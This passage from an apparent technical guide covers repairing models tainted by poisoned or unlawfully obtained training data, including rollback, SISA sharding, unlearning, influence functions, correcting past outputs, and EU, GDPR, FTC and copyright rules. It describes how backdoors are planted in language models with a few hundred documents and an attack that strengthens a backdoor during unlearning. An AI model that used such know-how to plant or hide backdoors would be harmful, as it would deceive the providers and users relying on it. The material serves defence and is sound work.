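Suppose the fraud company also finds 500 poisoned records in D4. A full reversion to v1 means retraining on 397,500 records. A partial reversion to v3 means retraining on only 199,500, which takes about half as long, but the new model still contains the influence of the 2,000 bad records in D2. Finishing six hours sooner saves $12,000 in fallback costs. If the remaining influence causes the model to miss an extra $500 of fraud an hour, the losses cancel that saving within a day.

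Partial reversion makes more sense when a complete one would cost too much. Suppose an attacker spreads 250 documents evenly through a language model's pretraining text. A snapshot taken 40% of the way through has been trained on about 100 of them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor, so the provider could restore that snapshot and continue on clean text. But it would have to know how many documents the attacker planted. If there were 2,500, the same snapshot would have been trained on about 1,000.

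### Sharded training for cheaper deletion

Splitting data into shards, described earlier as a defence against poisoning, can also reduce the computation needed to delete a record's influence from a model. *Machine Unlearning*, by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, first appeared in 2019 and developed this idea into a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). SISA trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' answers. It also divides each shard into slices, which the model learns in order, and saves a snapshot before each new slice. To delete a record, the provider restores the model for that shard to the snapshot taken before the record's slice, then retrains it from there without the record.

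In a simple version with 1,500,000 records, ten shards and ten slices per shard, each slice holds 15,000 records and the model trains on it once. The provider has to retrain on all ten slices if the record is in the first slice, but only on one if it is in the last. On average it retrains on 5.5 slices, or 82,500 records, which is 5.5% of the total.

That calculation is for a single record, such as when one customer asks for deletion. If the provider had assigned records at random, the 2,000 poisoned records would be spread over all ten shards, with about 20 in every slice. The provider would have to retrain all ten models almost from the start, and the saving would disappear.

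The provider could instead put all of S7's records in the same shard. Removing S7 would then affect only one model, and the poison could change only one vote in the meantime. But that model would have little training data on the payments that other suppliers see. For large language models, SISA and the voting defence both give each model too little text.

### Unlearning without retraining

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang and notes that privacy law increased interest in it. Full retraining and SISA are exact methods, because they produce a model that never saw the deleted data. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing weights, with the aim of getting close to the retrained model at a fraction of the cost. Three common approaches are:

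- training further on clean data, so that the model gradually overwrites what it learned from the bad records
- gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the bad records so that the model gets worse at them
- dampening, which finds the weights that matter much more for the bad records than for the rest and shrinks them

Clean training may leave the bad behaviour in place, as Hu and colleagues found with their backdoored agents. Gradient ascent can damage useful knowledge, because a poisoned payment record has much in common with a clean one. Dampening can do similar damage when the model uses the same weights for both kinds of record.

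Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical limit on how much the resulting model can differ from a retrained one. When the estimated error passes that limit, the provider has to retrain the model. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues that exploits this rule. The attacker supplies training data designed to cause large errors when deleted, which forces the provider to retrain so often that unlearning no longer saves computation.

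In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested whether approximate unlearning removes poison from image classifiers and language models. According to the summary in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), they trained a model on clean data plus a poisoned set, which contained either a backdoor or a targeted attack meant to change the answer to particular inputs. They then applied unlearning methods to the poisoned set and compared the result with what they would expect from a model trained only on the clean data.

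They also devised a more sensitive test. They added random noise to some training examples, unlearned those examples, and checked whether the model still responded to that particular noise. A model that had never seen the examples would not respond to it in this way.

The unlearning methods didn't fully remove the attacks, even with a fairly generous amount of computing power. According to *The Unseen Threat*, traces remained in the model's internal representations and in its boundaries between classes. The setting favoured unlearning, because the researchers knew exactly which examples were poisoned.

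A provider usually knows less. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes the fraction of bad data that has been identified with a simple ratio:

γ = identified bad records / all bad records

It reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when γ falls below 0.8. If D2 contains 4,000 poisoned records and the fraud company has found 2,000 of them, γ is 0.5. The company can't calculate γ because it doesn't know how many poisoned records D2 contains.

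Retraining also works less well when some of the poisoned data has not been found, because the remaining poison puts the trigger back into the new model (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). An unlearning method could in principle do better than retraining here, if it generalises from the known examples to the whole trigger. Schoepf and Foster's method, a form of dampening that copes better with outliers, reduced the average loss of accuracy from unlearning to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

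### Newer methods, and new problems

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) starts from the idea that a backdoor and a model's ordinary knowledge correspond to different directions of change in the weights. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on more examples containing the trigger and records how the weights move. That movement indicates the backdoor's direction, so the defender can shift the weights the opposite way.

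The method requires full access to the weights. It is easier when the defender also has examples of the real trigger. A defender who has only some clean data must first estimate the trigger, which raises the same difficulties as searching a finished model for backdoors.

*InstantForget* (2026) proposes a method that resets some of the model's internal features while the model processes an input, without changing the weights. A provider could deploy such a method quickly because it needs no training. But the stored weights are unchanged, so the backdoor may return if anyone copies, quantizes or fine-tunes them without the reset. The provider would have to treat the reset as part of the approved release, like the system prompt and the filters.

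Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) presents an attack in which the planted backdoor is weak during normal training and grows stronger when the provider unlearns certain clean data. In some cases its success rate more than doubled. The usual measures of unlearning looked similar for poisoned and clean models, so they did not reveal the attack. A provider that accepts deletion requests from outsiders should repeat its backdoor tests after unlearning, even when the deleted records were harmless.

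*The Unseen Threat* found a related weakness in models trained only on clean data. After unlearning, a model could still be distinguished from a retrained one using slightly altered versions of the deleted examples. Testing only the exact deleted records is therefore not enough. For poisoned data, the relevant tests use new inputs containing the trigger and variations on it.

There is little reason to accept the uncertainties of unlearning for a fraud model that takes 12 hours to retrain. The case for unlearning is stronger for a large language model that would take months to retrain. Even then, it is better to use unlearning as a temporary measure, with filters and close monitoring, than as grounds for removing the taint from the model's lineage record. If the model passes a test on a known trigger, that trigger no longer works under the tested conditions, but an attacker may have planted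 another.

### Finding the responsible data when records are incomplete

Repair depends on knowing which data to remove. If the provider has only a bad output and incomplete records, it has to work backwards from the output to the data. Comparing stored versions can narrow the search to one batch, as described earlier. For a small model, the provider can then continue the search by experiment.

Suppose D2 came from eight suppliers of similar size and nobody knows which one caused the fault. The provider restores v1 and trains it on the records from four of them. If the fault appears, the responsible supplier is probably one of those four. If not, it is probably one of the other four. Two more rounds of halving identify a single supplier. The three runs use about 50,000, 25,000 and 12,500 records, fewer in total than one ordinary update uses. The method fails if the fault appears only when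 poisoned records from several suppliers are combined, or if a smaller batch contains too few poisoned records to have an effect.

Influence functions estimate the effect of a record without retraining:

Change in loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(record)

Training is meant to reduce the loss, L, which here measures how badly the model predicts the output under investigation. The formula estimates how much higher that loss would be if the record had been left out of training. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss changes with each weight, n is the number of training records, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. A large positive result suggests the record helped produce the output.

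*Delta-Influence* adapts this for poisoned image models. It starts from an affected test image, alters the data in ways that should break the poison's effect, and measures how the influence scores change. It flags records whose influence falls sharply as suspect. Its tests included Witches' Brew, an attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so checking labels would not reveal them.

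The computing required rises steeply for language models. H has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with ten million weights would need 100 trillion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every candidate document, and calculating gradients for all of the text takes about as much computing as another full pass through the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied an approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). To save computing, they could first select passages with wording similar to the output, but this may discard a poisoned document that shares no words with the behaviour it causes.

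These estimates are hard to verify at that scale, because a direct check means retraining the model without the suspect documents. Even accurate estimates could miss poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 300 documents and 250 are enough to create the backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the estimated effect of each could be close to zero even though together they cause the backdoor.

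Searching the training text takes much less computation once someone has built an index. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, finds exact matches between a model's answer and several trillion tokens of training text within seconds. It needs the full training data, which the institute publishes for its own models. A search works well when the provider has a distinctive phrase to look for, such as a trigger that a backdoor scanner has recovered. It can't find a paraphrase, or the plausible number sequences that pass a trait from one model to another in subliminal learning.

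An exact match also doesn't prove that a document caused the output, since the model may have learned the same phrase from many other pages. The provider should treat the results of both methods as leads. It can then check where the suspect documents came from and, if the model is small enough, retrain it without them to see whether the fault disappears.

### Outputs that consumers have already used

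Repairing a model corrects only its future answers. If v2 to v5 scored a million payments a day for 120 days, the fraud company has 120 million scores from tainted models. At 1,000 payments a second, one machine could score them all again in about 33 hours, provided the company kept the inputs. If the company has found the trigger, it can first search the logs for payments that contain it. If one payment in 100,000 does, only 1,200 need urgent examination.

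Scoring the rest will turn up many differences, but poison doesn't cause all of them, because two clean models trained with different random seeds will also disagree on some payments. The company can measure this ordinary variation by training a second repaired version with a new seed. If the two repaired versions disagree on 0.5% of payments and the old v5 disagrees with each of them on 0.6%, most of the differences are probably ordinary variation.

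Dell has filed patent applications on several methods for deciding which outputs to correct. In one, 18/147,756, the provider produces a replacement output with an untainted version of the model, measures how much it differs from the original output, and acts if the difference exceeds a threshold. A fraud-detection company should compare the decisions as well as the scores. If it approves payments that score below 0.5, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the decision, but a move from 0.05 to 0.40 does not.

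The 2026 patent by Ezrielev and colleagues, US 12,626,160, granted on 12 May 2026, is the one about hardware chosen on a poisoned model's recommendation. Once the provider has estimated the shortfall, it applies two tests in a fixed order:

1. Is the confidence in the estimate above its threshold? If not, the provider takes no action, however large the estimated shortfall.
2. Is the shortfall, which the patent calls the deviation, above its threshold? If so, the provider adds hardware.

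The claims give no number for either threshold. When both are met, the method can choose the extra components by weighing their price against how much they improve performance.

Checking confidence first avoids shipping equipment on a guess, but it ignores large losses that are uncertain. With a 90% threshold, the provider would ignore a possible $1 million shortfall estimated at 60% confidence and correct a $10,000 one estimated at 95%. A better rule would send the $1 million case to an investigator. The patent's remedy also assumes that adding something can fix the mistake. A bank can refund a blocked customer or reopen a closed account, but it may never recover money that a thief has withdrawn.

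Prosecution Insights' *Managing impact of poisoned inferences on inference consumers* covers a more troubling patent application, 18/459,133. The provider estimates the harm by comparing a consumer that used a poisoned output with one that used a similar output from a different model. If the estimated harm is below a threshold, the provider lets the first consumer keep using the output without telling it that the output is poisoned. In one version of the claim, the consumer sets the threshold.

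On 16 March 2026 the examiner rejected this application for the third time. She found the main claims unclear about who suffers the impact, and considered them an abstract idea and obvious in light of earlier work. The rejection wasn't final.

The comparison also has a practical weakness, because two businesses may do different things for reasons unrelated to the model. If a provider sent millions of notices about trivial changes, people would soon learn to ignore them. But a provider often doesn't know what a consumer did with an output. A small change in a fraud score may be harmless to a shop that uses the score once but important to a bank that stores it in a customer's credit history. The provider can avoid both problems by sending urgent notices for outputs that changed a decision and giving every consumer a searchable list of the rest.

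A useful notice lists the model version, the dates, the affected outputs and their replacements, and what the provider still doesn't know. Consumers who passed the outputs on need enough detail to warn their own customers. Anyone who trained another model on the outputs also needs the notice, since that model may be tainted. The provider should quickly tell S7, and any other company known to have bought the same records, about the poison.

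Recomputing outputs is less useful for a language model. Its answers vary from one run to the next, and a new answer doesn't undo an email that an agent has sent or remove a flaw from released software. The provider may also have deleted the conversations for privacy reasons. It can search any it still has for the known trigger or the behaviour it causes, starting with uses where the answers are likely to last, such as code, contracts and medical notes.

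### Repair when another company trained the model

If a provider has fine-tuned a downloaded model and the fault is in its own fine-tuning data, it can remove the bad examples and fine-tune again from the developer's original weights, usually at modest cost. If the fault is in the original model, every version the provider has built from it is affected. Further fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor but can't be relied on to remove it, so it is safer to switch to a different base model or a corrected release from the developer. Either way, the provider has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, which it can do only if it kept the data and settings.

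Companies that fine-tune through an API can also delete the tuned model and tune again on a corrected dataset, provided the developer still offers the same base model. They can't dampen weights or subtract a backdoor's direction, because they don't have access to the weights.

A provider that only calls an API should first check the material it adds to requests. If the bad data is a document in its own search index, deleting the document immediately corrects later answers without any training, except for answers the provider has stored for reuse. If the fault is in the model, only the developer can repair it, but the provider can block a known trigger before it reaches the API, switch to an unaffected version or supplier, and send the developer the inputs and outputs that demonstrate the problem. The provider still has to find and correct the answers it has already passed on, which requires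 its own logs.

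## When the law requires data records or takes a model out of service

A provider that finds bad training data can usually choose how to repair its model, but the law sometimes limits that choice. The provider may have a duty to document its training data or to correct or withdraw a system, or it may be ordered to delete a model. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't satisfy the others. For example, a developer could publish an accurate list of its sources but have had no right to use some of them.

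| Rule | Legal effect | Who has to comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Publish a summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| California's AB 2013 | Publish a summary of training datasets | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Since 1 January 2026 |
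| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Document and check datasets | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system | Providers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model at the European Commission's request | Developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 |
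| EU data protection law | Erase data, and possibly the model | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Already applies |
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | Delete data and models | The company named in the order | Case by case |

### Public summaries of training data

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Developers use it to identify the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed and user data, and the models that generated any synthetic data. For text and images collected from the web, a large developer lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each, but doesn't have to list individual pages or works.

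A company that fine-tunes another developer's model usually doesn't have to publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. It must then publish a summary, but only of the data it added.

Developers must also keep fuller technical documentation, including where the data came from and how they filtered it, and give some of this information to companies that build on the model. A provider that only calls an API can therefore learn more than the public, though still much less than the developer knows. Article 91 allows the European Commission to request the documentation.

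California's AB 2013 covers generative systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer first used it. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model for public use can count as a developer too. The fraud model in the earlier examples produces a score rather than text or images, so the law wouldn't apply to it.

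OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries that describe broad categories of data, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users, with few details about individual datasets. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would violate its freedom of speech and force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

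A newspaper can use these summaries to find out whether its website was a major source, and a company choosing an API can check whether the developer used a dataset that researchers have since found to be poisoned. But neither law requires a hash of the data or a signed record connecting it to the weights. If a developer left out a dataset, a reader would be unlikely to notice. Two models trained on different versions of the listed data could also have the same summary. A provider that wants to show which data went into a model still needs commitments and training records like those described earlier. The voluntary provenance standards can help it fill in the summary consistently, but they don't prove which data it used.

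### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. Under Article 10, the provider must document how it collected its data, where the data came from and how it labelled and cleaned it. The provider must also examine whether the data is fit for its purpose. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires providers to take suitable measures against data poisoning.

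These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

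A model that only detects payment fraud probably won't be high-risk under the AI Act. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. If a bank used the same scores to decide who gets a loan, however, the exception might no longer apply. A provider therefore needs to know how its consumers use the outputs, as well as the purpose for which it sold them.

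Once the duties apply, Article 20 will require a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell distributors and the organisations using the system. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

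Suppose a lender's credit model was trained on poisoned records from supplier S7. The lineage alert alone wouldn't prove that the model breaks the rules, but a test showing that it wrongly rejects some applicants would give the lender a strong reason to think so. The lender could still compare the costs of a fallback and a rollback, but it could no longer use the expense of the fallback as a reason to do nothing.

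### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

For general-purpose models, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act separately allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask the developer to take steps to comply with the documentation duties. If it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern, it can ask for measures to reduce a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

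To carry out such an evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or its source code, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may also hold a formal discussion with the developer before requesting measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

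The Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and no case of the Commission using it appears to be public so far.

In principle, even a missing training summary could lead the Commission to request a model's withdrawal, because providing the summary is one of the documentation duties. But the Commission would have to justify taking a model off the market over missing documents when it could ask for them first. A serious safety problem is a more plausible reason. In either case, companies that build on the model could lose it through no fault of their own, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 under the US export order.

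### When unlawful training affects later use

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on that person. If a developer trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, it may be unlawful for anyone to keep serving that model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national data protection authorities and a European supervisor, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. The opinion distinguishes three situations, depending on whether the model still contains personal data and who deploys it (EDPB, 2024).

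If a company trains a model unlawfully and then deploys it with personal data still in it, the deployment isn't automatically unlawful. Authorities have to consider whether training and deployment serve separate purposes and how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the deployment. If the company claims a legitimate interest in deploying the model, the unlawful training counts in the assessment of that claim, partly because people may not expect such use of their data. If an authority orders the company to delete the data, it can't continue processing that data in the deployed model.

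In the second situation, another company deploys the model and must make its own appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB expects the company to check the source of the data, including whether it came from a breach, and whether a court or authority has already found the processing unlawful. The depth of the assessment depends on the risk to the people whose data went into the model. A developer's statement under the AI Act that a high-risk system complies with data protection law can count as evidence, but it is not conclusive.

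A provider can't defend itself just by saying that somebody else trained the model. If a regulator had publicly ruled against the developer, a provider that adopted the model without checking would be in a weak position. The provider can't inspect the original dataset, but it can save the developer's documentation, search for rulings and ask direct questions. A dated record of those checks helps it show what it knew when it chose the model.

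In the third situation, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect it. The developer has to show that the model is anonymous, not just claim it. Elsewhere in the opinion, the EDPB asks whether the chance of extracting people's data from the model, or obtaining it through ordinary queries, is more than insignificant. The GDPR still applies to new personal data that users enter after deployment, but the EDPB judges the use of that data separately from the original training.

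If a company trains a model unlawfully, authorities can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing or order the company to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, and authorities can consider whether retraining would fix the problem and is technically and financially feasible. A provider that can restore a clean snapshot and retrain in 12 hours can therefore offer a practical alternative. For a provider that can't retrain, approximate unlearning is harder to rely on because traces of the data may remain.

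The opinion guides national authorities and leaves individual cases to them. It deals only with the lack of a legal basis for processing data, so a company whose model passes this analysis could still breach other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to tell people how it uses their data. National law can be stricter too. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

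Some of the safeguards the EDPB suggests fit into ordinary data vetting. One is to wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object. A provider that already quarantines new data to vet it could accept objections during the same period.

### Model deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required companies to delete models built on wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces it to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, in which the FTC ordered the company to delete algorithms derived even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users.

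The next case concerned Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021) reports that the FTC alleged Everalbum had promised to apply facial recognition only if users turned it on, when only some users had that choice. The FTC also alleged that the company misled people about whether it kept their photos after they deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

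The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within 90 days, it had to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. It also had to delete face embeddings, lists of numbers computed from people's faces, unless the users had agreed to their creation. For each deletion, the company had to give the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

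Suppose the FTC applied the same wording to the fraud model because S7 had obtained its payment records illegally. S7 supplied only 40,000 of the 1,500,000 records used by v5, or 2.7%, but the wording sets no minimum share. The company would have to delete versions v2 to v5, including the stored snapshots. It could keep v1 and retrain from it without S7's records. Unlearning would be riskier, since an adjusted v5 would still be a model developed partly with those records.

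Without a lineage graph, nobody could safely swear that v1 was clean, and the company might have to destroy every version. An order could also conflict with the usual advice to keep an isolated sample of bad data as evidence. The Everalbum order allows Everalbum to keep material that a government agency requests or that another legal duty requires it to keep, but makes no general exception for internal investigations.

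In 2022 the FTC used the remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The FTC alleged that they marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected personal information without their parents' permission. The companies had to delete the illegally collected data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty. They could keep data if they later obtained parental consent for it.

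The 2023 proposed order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete images collected because of its facial recognition system, along with any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same, according to the FTC. A provider under such an order would have to know who received copies of its data and models. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes a wider expansion of this deletion remedy since its early use against models built on unlawfully collected data.

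The FTC has continued to require data deletion. A proposed order would require a toymaker to delete personal information collected in violation of children's privacy rules (Alston & Bird, 2025). A proposed 2026 settlement would require the location-data company Kochava to delete sensitive location data or make it non-sensitive if the company hasn't confirmed consent (Proskauer, *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat*, 2026).

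The FTC was less willing to order model deletion in its March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid. The agency alleged that OkCupid had broken its own privacy policy by giving an outside company access to nearly three million user photos. The settlement prohibited OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but the terms the FTC announced didn't require anyone to delete photos or models.

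The recipient was Clarifai, an AI company that had trained facial recognition models on the photos. The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* reported that Douglas Farrar, a former FTC official, criticised the agency for taking no action on those models. On the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletion of data and algorithms was viewed as one of the "more extreme measures", though all options remained available. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* took his remarks as a sign that the agency might abandon the remedy.

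CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress on 16 April that it had deleted any models trained on it. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company still deleted the material. It confirmed the deletion nearly 12 years after receiving the photos in 2014, and didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

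### Whether a model contains copies of protected works

If a model's weights contain copies of protected works, copyright law may require the provider to get permission to keep and copy the model, even if filters stop the model from reproducing those works for users. Two courts reached different conclusions on this issue in November 2025.

On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, which the court treated as evidence that the models had memorised them. The court held that storing the lyrics in the weights was a form of copying. It found that an EU copyright exception for text and data mining didn't apply, because the copies went beyond what was needed to analyse the data. The court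 also held OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the infringing answers.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible object such as a set of weights could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because its weights didn't store or reproduce Getty's images. Getty won a limited trade mark claim over some generated images that included its watermark.

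The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts applied different laws to different models and the German court had recognisable lyrics in evidence. The London court also did not decide whether training on Getty's images would have been lawful in the United Kingdom, because Getty dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place there.

The Munich ruling was open to appeal when the court issued it, and in December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". A provider should check the outcome of any appeal before relying on either judgment.

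Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that blocks song lyrics reduces infringing answers but leaves the copies in the weights, so the developer would still need a licence or a model that no longer contains the lyrics. The London ruling makes it easier to keep distributing a model trained abroad if its weights hold no copies, but it gives no general permission to produce outputs that copy protected works. A provider serving both countries can test whether simple prompts make its model reproduce long passages from known works. Such passages are strong evidence of memorisation, but a test that finds none does not rule it out, because other prompts might produce them.
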